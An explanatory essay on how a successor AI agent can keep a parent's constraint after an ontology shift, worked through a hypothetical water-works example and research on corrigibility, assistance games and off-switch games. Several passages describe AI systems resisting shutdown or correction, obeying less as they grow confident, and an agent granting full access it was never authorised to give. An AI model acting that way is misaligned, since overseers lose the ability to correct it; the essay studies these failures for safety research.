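# When a successor AI should ask its parent agent or a human what a constraint means

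## What happens to a constraint when a successor thinks in different concepts?

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal. Its designers usually also give it constraints, which limit what it may do, such as a spending cap or a ban on deleting certain files or releasing contaminated water. Every constraint uses concepts, and an agent can apply a constraint only if it can recognise the things those concepts refer to. An agent's world model, or ontology, is the set of things and properties it uses to represent the world.

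A company may replace an AI agent with a new model, engineers may modify it, or the agent may build another agent to take over its work. The earlier agent is the parent agent, and the later one, which has to keep the same constraint, is the successor. If the successor's world model has no exact counterpart for some concept the parent used, the change is called an ontology shift, and someone has to work out what the constraint now forbids. One proposal is that the successor should apply its own translation where it is confident and otherwise ask the parent agent or a human overseer. Whether that is a good idea depends first on how serious the translation problem is.

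### Why the old rule returns no answer

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) discusses goals rather than constraints. It treats a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to every state the agent can represent, with higher numbers for better states. De Blanc argues that because a function returns values only for inputs in its domain, one defined over the states of an old ontology has no value for any state in the agent's new ontology. The agent can't compare plans until it has translated the function into the new ontology.

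His example is an agent taught classical physics that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum ontology, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent still has the goal in memory, but nothing in its new ontology to apply it to.

De Blanc's argument about utility functions also applies to constraints. A constraint is a function with only two outputs, allowed and forbidden, while a utility function has a whole scale of them, but the argument doesn't depend on that scale.

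Programmers could avoid the problem in two ways, neither very attractive. They could define everything in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its ontology changes. De Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent care about the world outside it, and a signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. For example, an agent that must keep a sensor reading low can move the sensor. Programmers could instead forbid the agent to leave its old ontology. *Ontology identification*, a reference article on the forum LessWrong, explores this option with an admittedly unrealistic agent that tries to make as much diamond as possible and can only consider universes made of indivisible classical atoms. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest hypothesis available to it is that a gigantic computer, itself made of classical atoms,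 is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's camera. The agent then tries to maximise diamond in the universe that contains the computer, with unpredictable effects on ours.

The remaining option is to translate between the ontologies. De Blanc looks for a map φ from states of the new ontology to states of the old one. If U is the old utility function, then applying φ and then U gives a utility function on the new ontology. The map can be uncertain, so that a new state corresponds to several old states with different probabilities. To choose φ, he also uses a map in the other direction and requires each model to be able to simulate the other. For example, if we translate a new state into the old ontology, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back, it should match what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also agree about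 what the agent will see. He measures the mismatches with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and has a program search for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

He tried this on a corridor. The agent believes it is in a corridor of four places, can move left or right, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to be at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. The best map from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one with near certainty, which preserved the goal. It matched the new middle place to the old second place with probability 0.503 and to the old third place with probability 0.496.

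That middle place matters more for constraints than it did for de Blanc's goal. Suppose the agent had also been ordered never to stand on the second place. After the shift, the best available translation would give about even odds that the order covers the middle of the corridor, and studying the two models further wouldn't settle the question. The search also got stuck at several different local optima, depending on where it started, so two runs could give different translations. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to a certain class of ontologies and is not computationally tractable for large ones.

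It would be easy to conclude that translation is hopeless, which seems too strong. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that different minds mostly do end up with similar concepts. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have done most of the work of picking out possible meanings before they hear it, and today's neural networks seem to contain a good deal of structure that humans can interpret. The two also prove when a translation must exist. Take two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables, where each agent's variables fully account for the way the observations hang together. The first agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever the second agent uses, exactly when two conditions hold:

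- Mediation: once the variable is known, the separate observations carry no further information about each other.
- Redundancy: any one of the observations is enough to work out the variable.

Their standard example is a gas at equilibrium. Every chunk has the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the chunks are independent of each other. So the temperature concept used by de Blanc's agent may be easier to translate into a successor's concepts than he supposed.

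A concept like "contaminated", defined as "contains something on this list", looks like a worse candidate. Two samples from one well-mixed tank will agree on whether a listed substance is present, so redundancy roughly holds. But they will also have similar salt levels, acidity and many other properties that aren't on the list, so mediation fails and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. Even when the theorem does apply, it shows only that a translation exists, and the successor may not have found it.

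### Passing a constraint on

Translation is part of a wider problem that Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call robust delegation, which is how an initial agent can make a more intelligent successor that reliably pursues the initial agent's goals. Each agent has all the power in one sense, the initial agent because it decides what to build and the successor because it is much smarter. They compare this with royal succession, or with setting up an organisation that has to keep its purpose over time.

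Delegating to a successor looks hard for both agents. The parent may be unable to write out exactly what it wants, yet it wants the successor to have enough autonomy to learn things the parent never knew. The successor has to respect the goals of something that "Embedded Agency" describes as "stupid, manipulable, and not even using the right ontology". The paper compares the successor to an adult trying to help a toddler whose picture of the world makes no sense, and who will seem to want almost anything if the adult sets up the questions in the right way.

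They also see no deep difference between building a successor and keeping one's own goals stable while learning. For this purpose, an agent that learns enough becomes its own successor. Its concepts can change without a revolution in physics. *Ontology identification* points out that an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything new about what diamonds are.

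*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) addresses whether a parent will pass a constraint on at all. It defines a corrigible agent as one that cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it or shut it down, and it allows such an agent to create new agents only if they are corrigible too. In the paper's toy model, an agent with a shutdown button, this requirement becomes the fourth of five desiderata. The agent should have an incentive to build successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands. Nayebi (2026) still uses the five desiderata as the definition of corrigibility.

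The requirement is difficult to meet. Soares and colleagues tested a technique called utility indifference, which adds correcting terms to the agent's utility function so that it expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. This removes the motive to block the button, at least by the simple manipulations they first considered, but it also removes any motive to preserve the button's effect. Their example is an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building project. Making the machines stop on command would take it a little extra time, and they prove that it will not spend even the smallest amount, however much damage unstoppable machines would do after a shutdown order.

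Even if somebody solves this and the parent wants its successor to keep the constraint, the desideratum doesn't specify what keeping it means once the concepts have changed. Even "shut down" can be unclear. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent halfway through constructing a building should stop all its machines at once, possibly endangering people nearby, or first take down what it has put up.

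### The water works

A worked example makes this easier to see. The numbers in it are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic, and describe no real plant.

An AI agent runs a water works and must not release "contaminated" water into a river. The parent agent knows 40 listed substances and has always treated water as contaminated if it contained one of them. Its successor has no such list at the bottom of its world model. It models molecules and living things. Looking back through every case the parent ever decided, it finds three candidate translations, that is, three restatements of the constraint in its own concepts which fit all of them:

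- T1: water is contaminated if it contains one of the listed substances. The successor gives this a weight (a probability of being what the constraint means) of 0.90.
- T2: the breakdown products of those substances count too. Weight 0.08.
- T3: anything that kills fish counts. Weight 0.02.

T2 forbids everything T1 forbids, and T3 forbids everything T2 forbids. The three candidates could all fit the record because the parent never had to rule on water that was free of the listed substances but either contained their breakdown products or killed fish for some other reason, such as a lack of oxygen.

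The successor now has 1,000 releases planned. None contains a listed substance, so T1 allows them all.

| Planned releases | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 960 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 30 | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| 10 | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |

A release that the constraint really allows is worth 1. One that it really forbids costs 20. Holding the water back is worth 0.

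### Translating the words or pointing at the parent

One method is to translate the constraint explicitly, restating it once in the successor's concepts and then applying the restatement. De Blanc's map does this. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) suggests another way. The designers describe what they care about in text, images, tables or mathematics, and the agent matches those descriptions to structures in whatever model of the world it learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching, which is a nuisance, but somebody will probably notice it.

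A wrong match is worse because the work continues. Suppose the water works adopts T1, by far the most likely candidate, and makes all 1,000 releases. If T1 is right, the total is 1,000. If T2 is right, ten of the releases were forbidden and the total is 990 − 200 = 790. If T3 is right, forty were forbidden and the total is 960 − 800 = 160. The successor's own records look the same in all three cases and show no violations. Forty releases kill fish whichever candidate is right, and someone downstream may well see the dead fish, but under T1 they are not evidence of contamination. If the works adopts T3 to be safe, the total is 960 whichever candidate is right, and if T1 is right, the works holds back forty releases that the constraint allowed and never finds out.

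More testing on old cases does not help to choose between T1, T2 and T3. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) describes a sound translation as one that attaches different symbols to the same objects, as "red" and the Latin "rubrum" pick out the same red things. All three translations pass this test on every object the parent judged. They differ only on objects it never judged, so choosing one decides how the constraint applies to those objects. *Ontology identification* gives the case of an agent that values diamonds made of carbon and then learns about neutrons. Any redefinition of "carbon" in terms of protons and neutrons settles whether carbon-14, with two extra neutrons, still counts, even if nobody meant to raise the question.

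The other pure method is a pointer, an instruction to obey whatever the parent meant, without restating it. This lets the successor avoid committing to T1 or T3 at the handover. In *The Pointers Problem*, Abram Demski describes having the goal of cooperating with humans without yet having a full description of what they want. He imagines people who want to get rid of depression and think of it as one thing, and an AI that sees a cluster of linked symptoms with no single thing behind them. Demski would have the AI use whichever models track what people care about, judged by those people's own standards. It should not try to convince people that depression is cured, or fall back on the cruder human model, because it would then do the job badly. Similarly, the successor at the water works could know far more toxicology than its parent and still defer to the parent on what "contaminated" was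 for.

But a pointer works only if the successor can consult the parent or has a model of it faithful enough to give the answers it would have given. Suppose the operators deleted the parent at the handover and kept only its log of decisions. The instruction "release nothing the parent would have called contaminated" still applies, but the only evidence of what the parent would have said is the log, which fits T1, T2 and T3 equally well. The successor must again choose a translation, with the same forty releases in doubt.

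A successor may be unable to identify its parent or programmer even if they are still around, because it has to pick them out by a description, and that description relies on concepts the successor may not share. *Ontology identification* gives the example of an agent whose instructions identify its programmers as things made of carbon atoms, but whose model of the world now contains only quantum fields. Demski and Garrabrant raise the same worry about how a learning system can robustly identify "humans".

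Demski adds that two ontologies may have no good translation between them, in which case he would want the system to fail gracefully rather than use the best translation available. For the water works, that translation is T1, and using it would mean going ahead with all forty doubtful releases. Under the mixed scheme, the successor would ask the parent about those forty while the parent is still available.

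## How would a successor act where its translation is sure and ask where it is not?

Under the mixed scheme, the successor at the water works doesn't have to choose between T1, T2 and T3 at the handover. It keeps all three and checks each planned release against them:

1. Form the candidate translations and give each a weight.
2. Test the next planned action against every candidate.
3. If they all allow the action, take it. If they all forbid it, drop it.
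4. If they disagree, take the safe default (what the successor does while it waits for an answer) and send a query to the respondent, who is either the parent agent or a human overseer.
5. Record the answer together with the case.
6. Discard every candidate that the answer refutes and share out its weight among the others in proportion.
7. Return to step 2, and retest any actions still on hold.

Here the safe default is to keep the water in a tank. The successor makes 960 releases at step 3 and holds the other 40 at step 4.

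Step 6 depends on whether the respondent rules on a single case or corrects the concept. If the parent forbids one of the ten releases that contain breakdown products, T1 is wrong, and T2's weight rises from 0.08 to 0.80 and T3's from 0.02 to 0.20. If the respondent instead explains that "contaminated" meant unfit to drink, none of the three candidates has that meaning, so the successor has to go back to step 1, and some of the 960 agreed releases may now be in doubt.

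The respondent may also not know. That answer rules out none of the candidate translations, so the successor leaves the water in the tank and can ask someone else. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop for language models with ambiguous tasks. It treats wrong answers and "I don't know" as random noise and leaves them out of its model. A successor that discards candidates permanently has to account for wrong answers, because a single one can remove the right candidate.

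Researchers have already built something close to this for robots. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2022) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that must not roll off a staircase or over electrical cords. It's hard to define "safe" in terms of the robot's sensor readings, so the robot looks for situations where its remaining hypotheses about safety conflict, and a person labels those situations safe or unsafe between runs. Under some technical assumptions, the robot learns a nearly optimal policy that is safe with high probability.

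### Noticing a second meaning

The successor will never reach step 4 if it thinks of only one candidate at step 1. Eliezer Yudkowsky described this problem in *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a 2016 article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. The article starts from an old fable about a neural network that was trained to detect tanks hidden in a forest. All the photos with tanks came from sunny days and all those without came from cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise sunshine. A person looking at the photos might have noticed that the labels fitted "tanks", "sunny days" and "bright pictures" equally well, and asked which one was meant. An inductive ambiguity is a case like this, where more than one fairly simple concept fits the examples.

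The fable may never have happened, but Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, pass on a similar story from Tom Dietterich's laboratory. A classifier learned to identify types of bugs by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides, because the laboratory had made the slides for different bugs on different days. Taylor and colleagues want a system that recognises by itself when its training data are ambiguous in this way and asks the user only when it needs to.

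A successor can ask about borderline cases and still miss the intended concept. Suppose the tank network has settled on brightness and shows its user random patterns of pixels at medium brightness. The confused user labels them all "not tanks", and the network concludes that only very bright pictures count. Arbital therefore distinguishes finding the exact edge of a concept from noticing that the user could have meant another concept. A successor that had settled on T1 could make the same mistake by asking how many parts per billion of a listed substance make water contaminated. It would get a precise answer and still not know that breakdown products might also count.

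One reader of the page replied that a moderately sophisticated system could already predict what people would say about two proposed classifications, so the difficulty is getting it to care about asking. Another answered that the system can't rely on such predictions while it is still learning what a "user" is. The first reader seems mostly right about the water works, because a successor that models molecules and living things should easily think of breakdown products and dead fish.

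### Three rules for "sure"

Step 3 treats the successor as sure when all the candidates agree. This rule comes from learning theory, where *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies a learner that may reply "I don't know" a limited number of times but must be accurate whenever it answers. Under the rule, the successor makes 960 of the 1,000 releases and holds the other 40. None of the 960 is forbidden, whichever of T1, T2 and T3 is right.

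That guarantee depends on the right meaning being on the list, which Taylor and colleagues call a strong assumption. The successor also has to decide which candidates are plausible enough to consider. If it ignores candidates with a weight below 0.05, it excludes T3 and allows the thirty releases that only T3 forbids. But it can't consider every candidate that fits the record either. "Water is contaminated if it contains a listed substance or leaves the works after the handover" fits every case the parent decided, and it forbids all 1,000 releases.

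Under a threshold rule, the successor counts as sure once a single candidate has enough weight. T1 has a weight of 0.90, so with a threshold of 0.85 the successor applies T1 everywhere, makes all 1,000 releases and asks nothing. With a threshold of 0.95, it isn't sure of any candidate, and if it follows the rule literally, it holds all 1,000, including the 960 that no candidate forbids.

It makes more sense to apply the threshold to each release, by adding up the weights of the candidates that allow it. The total is 1.00 for the 960 releases, 0.98 for the thirty and 0.90 for the ten, so with a threshold of 0.95 the successor holds only the ten. (At the stakes in this example, releasing is better than holding on average if the probability that the constraint allows the release is above 20/21, or about 0.952.) If T3 is right, the order in which the releases come up then matters a good deal.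 If the thirty come up first, all of them go into the river. If the successor first asks about one of the ten, the parent forbids it, T3's weight rises to 0.20, and the successor holds the thirty as well.

Following the majority of the candidate translations is risky because the successor may not find out when the majority is wrong. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) shows that a learner choosing among N hypotheses by majority vote makes at most log₂ N wrong predictions, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses. This limit holds only if the learner finds out about each mistake. The water works' own records would show no violation, so a wrong candidate could survive any number of forbidden releases.

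Under the third rule, closeness, the successor is sure if a case is similar enough to one the parent has already decided. The result depends on how it measures similarity. If it compares only the amounts of the 40 listed substances, every planned release matches water the parent has already approved, because the amounts are all zero, and the successor lets all 1,000 go out. If it instead uses a full chemical analysis and a test on live fish, and 100 of the 960 agreed releases are saltier than anything in the parent's log, it holds those 100 as well as the disputed 40.

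| Rule | Released at once | Held for a query | Forbidden releases if T1 / T2 / T3 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates agree | 960 | 40 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| One candidate has at least 0.85 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 / 10 / 40 |
| Candidates allowing the release total at least 0.95 | 990 | 10 | 0 / 0 / 30 |
| Close to a past case on the listed substances | 1,000 | 0 | 0 / 10 / 40 |
| Close to a past case on the full analysis and fish test | 860 | 140 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

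(The table shows what each rule does before any answers arrive.)

If one of the three candidates is right, the 100 queries about salty water are unnecessary. But of these rules, only closeness can guard against the right meaning being missing from the list. If the parent would have objected to salty water, all three candidates are wrong, and a successor following the agreement rule would act without asking. A reasonable compromise is to act only when the candidates agree and the case is similar enough to something in the log. How the successor should measure its doubt is a larger problem.

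### Drawing the boundary narrowly

Yudkowsky's other proposal from 2016, in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, is to look for a simple concept that covers as few things as possible. For example, suppose someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "Odd numbers" fits, but it also includes −1 and enormous numbers that are nothing like the examples. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is more conservative. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is as narrow as possible, but it's just a list, so a system that used it could never accept anything new.

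Yudkowsky's example is a system that has to make a burrito after seeing five good ones. The simplest concept that fits the examples might include a poisoned burrito, unless the bad examples cover each kind of poison. With a conservative concept, the designers can rely more on good examples that happen not to be poisonous.

Taylor and colleagues suggest defining a conservative concept as the set of cases that are unambiguously positive. The successor should apply this definition to the water it may release, which at the water works gives the 960 releases on which T1, T2 and T3 agree. A successor could easily apply the definition to "contaminated" instead, but that would give T1, which forbids the least and is the most dangerous candidate if it's wrong.

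Arbital also suggests that a system could show the user any unusual step in a plan before acting, much as the successor does at step 4. It warns that a powerful system searching hard for the best option may still find a dangerous one that fits a conservative concept. For example, a successor under pressure to empty its tanks might find that releasing very hot water satisfies all three candidates, as long as the fish swim away in time. So it's worth checking how a release was chosen as well as whether the candidates agree on it.

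### Two questions or forty

If the successor applies each ruling only to the disputed release it asked about, it needs 40 answers. Li and colleagues call this memorization. It works for any constraint with a finite number of cases, but it may take as many questions as there are cases. In *Expectation Alignment* (2024), a robot asks its user about goals and forbidden states, and in the worst case it also has to ask about every state.

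But a ruling on one release is also evidence about what the constraint means. Suppose the successor first asks about one of the ten releases with breakdown products. If the parent allows it, T2 and T3 are both wrong and all 40 releases can go ahead. If the parent forbids it, T1 is wrong, and a second question about one of the other thirty decides between T2 and T3. So two questions are always enough if the answers are correct and the right meaning is on the list. This is the enumeration algorithm of Li and colleagues. Each time the learner says "I don't know", the answer it gets rules out at least one hypothesis, so with n hypotheses it needs at most n − 1 answers.

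The saving can be much larger. They give the example of a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. The learner doesn't know who either of them is. With ten patrons, there are 1,024 possible groups to memorise but only 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. However, as *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) points out, storing every hypothesis can take an exponential amount of memory. Three candidates are easy to list, but a real successor might have far too many.

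The successor could instead ask first about one of the thirty releases. It would still need at most two questions, but it would usually need both, because T1 and T2 both allow that release. With the weights in the example, starting with one of the ten takes 1.1 questions on average, and starting with one of the thirty takes 1.98.

Kobalczyk and colleagues recommend the yes-or-no question that splits the candidates as evenly as possible. They treat all candidates as equally likely because the weights the model would give them may be biased. By that standard the two starting questions tie, since each separates one candidate from the other two. They also consider asking the user to pick from a complete list. "Did you mean T1, T2 or T3?" would settle the meaning in one question, but a long list makes the user examine every option, and the parent may not have the concepts to understand the options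 in this one.

Asking as few questions as possible carries a risk that the bound doesn't account for. Suppose the parent would have forbidden releasing water with too little oxygen but doesn't mind breakdown products, so that it would allow the ten and forbid the thirty. None of the candidates fits that pattern. The successor asks about one of the ten, hears that it may go ahead, discards T2 and T3, and makes thirty forbidden releases. If it had asked one more question, about one of the thirty, the two answers together would have refuted all three candidates, and it would have known that its list was incomplete.

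### Acting before the answer comes

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) looks at what an agent should do while its instructions are still ambiguous. In the paper's example, Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target and should prefer dirt paths to grass. She has only thought about maps with dirt, grass and targets, so her function doesn't penalise lava. When the robot meets lava, it may drive in if it takes the function literally.

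They treat the function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, rather than as the definition of it. They assume that she is more likely to write a given function if it leads to good behaviour, by her true standards, in the setting she had in mind:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

Here w̃ is the set of weights Alice wrote down and w\* the set she really meant. M̃ is the training environment, φ(ξ) counts the features (such as squares of grass) along the path ξ that the robot takes there when it follows w̃, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. M̃ contains no lava, so the lava count is always zero and the true weight on lava does not affect the formula's value. What Alice wrote gives no evidence about lava, so the robot should stay as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. Similarly, the parent's log gives the successor no evidence about breakdown products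 in otherwise clean water.

The robot then draws a sample of reward functions that Alice might have meant and chooses the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. In simple grid worlds where it could identify each type of terrain directly, it reliably avoided the lava. It did worse when Alice defined her rewards on the output of a classifier that could recognise only dirt, grass and targets. The robot then had to infer what she meant from behaviour planned using that output, which made it harder to find a reward function that matched the behaviour.

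By this reasoning, the successor would hold all 40 disputed releases, because the worst case is −20 for a release and 0 for holding. Holding them is safe, but if T1 is right, which is 90 per cent likely, it gives up 40 units of value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their robot, which would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. They expect the key to solving it will be asking the designer follow-up questions.

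### When waiting does harm

The calculation for the 40 releases assumed no loss from holding water. Suppose instead that the tank is full and holding one more batch would flood the pump house, a loss of 25. Releasing the batch would then have the better worst case, −20 rather than −25, even though nobody has learned anything new about what "contaminated" means.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a similar problem in their appendix. Planning for the worst case requires a reference point, because rewards are meaningful only relative to each other. Of the several they tried, one made the robot stay where it was when it was very unsure, and another made it fall back on behaviour like that in training. The second worked best, which they think is probably because the new maps were similar enough to the old ones that a familiar route usually existed. They expect the right reference point to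 vary with the situation.

Falling back on familiar behaviour could go badly wrong at the water works. The parent always released water that contained none of the listed substances, so a successor that copied it would make all 40 disputed releases. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes earlier methods that give an agent a backup policy, a way of behaving already known to be safe. Nobody has shown that the parent's routine is safe for this kind of water, so it doesn't qualify as a backup policy, though it resembles one.

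A software's default setting is no more reliable. In *Just Do It!?* (2025), an agent running on GPT-4.1 had to share notes with someone the instruction said the user knew only slightly. Nobody had told the agent what level of access to give, so it left the setting on "Full Access" and shared them.

Doing nothing can also mean something different once the agent has started. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an irreversible early step limits every later correction, and that an unchecked assumption at step two carries into later steps. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* adds that an abort button has to stop both the agent and whatever it has set going, including any nanomachines it was building. But "freezing everything within reach" would itself be a huge intervention. At the water works, an operator who shuts a large valve too quickly mid-release can burst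 the pipe, so the successor needs a way to stop safely at any stage.

The tank will also fill up. If it has room for 15 batches and the answers are slow, the sixteenth disputed batch will overflow into the river without anyone having decided to release it. The successor has all 1,000 releases on its schedule and can see which 40 are in dispute, so it can put its two questions to the parent before the first disputed batch is due. It can also ask the operators in advance what to do when the tank is full. They may know of a second tank or a treatment plant, or they may have to choose between two bad options.

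## Why would a successor ask, and would it go on asking as it learns more?

Holding 40 releases while it waits for answers slows the successor down, and so far it does this only because its instructions require it. A successor with its own reason to ask would be more dependable, because it would have no motive to look for a way around the instruction. One way to give it such a reason is to leave it unsure of its goal and tell it that someone else knows more about that goal.

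### Two players with one goal

An assistance game is a model in which an agent serves a person's goal that it doesn't fully know and must learn. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between a human and a robot who both receive the same reward:

R(s, h, r; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, h is the human's action, r is the robot's action, and θ is what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and learns more by watching what the human does. It doesn't adopt the human's wants as its own, so if it learns that the human likes coffee in the morning, it should make coffee for the human rather than start wanting coffee itself.

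At the water works, the parent or a human overseer has the human's role, the successor has the robot's, and θ is the meaning of "contaminated". The successor starts with weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 on T1, T2 and T3. The model assumes that the respondent knows which of the three is right, but this may be false for a parent that has never thought about breakdown products.

Because the two players share a reward, the human has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, a human can make two items, and a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. But a robot that took this as a sign of what she wanted would probably make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8, when 50 of each would be worth 50. She does better to make one of each, which is worth 0.04 less than two paperclips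 but gives the robot much more information about what she wants.

The parent's log is like the two paperclips because it records what the parent did while doing its job. A parent trying to teach would also rule on some water samples that contain breakdown products before the handover.

### What a free, reliable answer is worth

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues use this kind of model to ask when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

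Let U be the value of the action to the human, which the robot doesn't know, and let being switched off be worth 0. Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the robot considers possible. A human who knows U will allow the action only when it does no harm, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. And it is always true that

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

So waiting is never worse than the better of the other two options, and it's strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The paper compares this to a standard theorem that free information never has a negative expected value.

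For one of the ten releases that T2 and T3 forbid, acting has an expected value of 0.90 × 1 − 0.10 × 20 = −1.1. Asking first has an expected value of 0.9, because the successor gains 1 when the answer is yes and loses nothing when it is no.

| Value per release | Release at once | Hold | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten that T2 and T3 forbid | −1.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The thirty that only T3 forbids | 0.58 | 0 | 0.98 |
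| The 960 that all three allow | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The thirty releases best support the model. If the successor couldn't ask, it would go ahead with all of them, because it thinks each is 98 per cent likely to be allowed. Asking still adds 0.40 per release, since it removes a 2 per cent chance of losing 20. For the 960, asking adds nothing. So the successor has a reason to ask about exactly the 40 releases in dispute, even if nobody orders it to.

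This works only if the answer depends on U. If the respondent tossed a coin, asking and obeying would be worth −0.55 for one of the ten and 0.29 for one of the thirty, and in both cases the successor would do better deciding for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point by comparing a human who presses the switch with a lightning bolt. Both stop the robot, but it learns something about its plan only from the human's decision.

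### When the respondent makes mistakes

Most respondents are somewhere between perfect and random. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve, the paper works out how much deferring gains over the robot's best alternative:

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

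μ is the robot's best estimate of U, and σ² measures its uncertainty. Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and E[π′] measures how much more readily the human allows better actions. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks, and the positive term shrinks with it. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring, and does worse by deferring if the human might make a mistake.

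The same thing happens at the water works. Suppose the parent gives a wrong answer with probability e, and the successor obeys every answer. Asking about one of the ten is then worth 0.9 − 2.9e, which beats holding as long as e is below about 0.31. For one of the thirty, the limit is about 0.29. So a parent that is wrong a quarter of the time is still worth obeying in both cases. But once the successor thinks the chance that a release is forbidden is only one in a thousand, it does better to ignore any parent that errs more than about 2 per cent of the time.

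The successor could also ask without promising to obey, but a promise only to ask is worth much less than a promise to abide by the answer. If asking takes no time or resources, the answer can't hurt the successor on average, because it can weigh the answer as evidence alongside everything else it knows. Suppose the parent errs 5 per cent of the time and the successor again sees one chance in a thousand that the release is forbidden. If the parent says no, that chance rises to about 0.019. Holding the water becomes the better choice only at about 0.048, so the successor releases it anyway.

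Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove a general version of this in *Should Robots be Obedient?* In their model, the human gives an order at every step and the robot decides whether to follow it. The best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, it does better by working out what the human wants and sometimes disobeying. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were right.

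That is good for the human as long as the robot's model is right. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots that didn't know about some of the features the human cared about. These robots obeyed less than they should have, and in some cases would have done better by simply following orders. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than blindly obedient ones. This gives the successor a reason to prefer listing too many candidates over too few.

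A short list of candidates can do serious damage here. Suppose again that the parent objects to water with too little oxygen but doesn't mind breakdown products. The successor is told that one of the ten releases may go ahead and that one of the thirty may not. No candidate fits both answers, but if the successor allows for a 5 per cent error rate, it can easily explain them by assuming that T1 is right and the parent made one mistake. T1's weight rises to about 0.97, and the successor releases the other 29 into the river. A second no about the thirty would make it hold the rest of them, but it would then put so much weight on T3 that it also held the nine remaining releases with breakdown products, which the parent doesn't object to.

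Some apparent mistakes come from the way people put the question. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person who judges options by two standards and can't rank them when the standards conflict. If the robot insists on a choice, she may choose differently on different days. She then looks unreliable to the robot, and a robot that is certain of its goal never defers to someone unreliable. The problem goes away if she can answer that the two options are incomparable. An overseer who cares about both fish and drinking water should be able to say so, and the successor can keep holding the water. This helps only when the person wasn't making a mistake. If she does err, Benavoli and colleagues still find that a robot without uncertainty has no reason to defer.

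They also simulated 1,000 assistance games in which the robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. The robot that kept only its best estimate of the human's utility never deferred. Three others, which kept some form of probability distribution, sometimes did. A successor that kept T1 and discarded the other candidates would behave like the first robot, even if T1 was the right choice on the evidence.

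### When the successor's own model is wrong

Milli and colleagues suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period and checks how often the orders match what its own model would have chosen. If they differ too often, it goes on obeying. With a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing, and no worse when they weren't.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case, close to an ontology shift, that the test can't catch. The human keeps choosing a better action over a worse one, but the robot's world model treats the two as a single action. The robot predicts that the human will do "the action", and it's right every time. When the trial ends, it carries out the worse version and keeps doing so. The water works could have this problem if the parent always opened a large valve slowly and its successor's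 world model contained only "open the valve". The successor would pass any test of predicting the parent, and might then burst a pipe by opening the valve too fast.

Carey's main example is a simple programming error. An AI can take a safe option worth 1 or a gamble equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a sign error makes the AI value the −50 outcome at +54, so it takes the gamble no matter what the human says. This alone lowers the average value by 2.5, more than all the other cases can add. A shutdown button doesn't help if the AI decides whether to obey it, because its faulty values give it no reason to.

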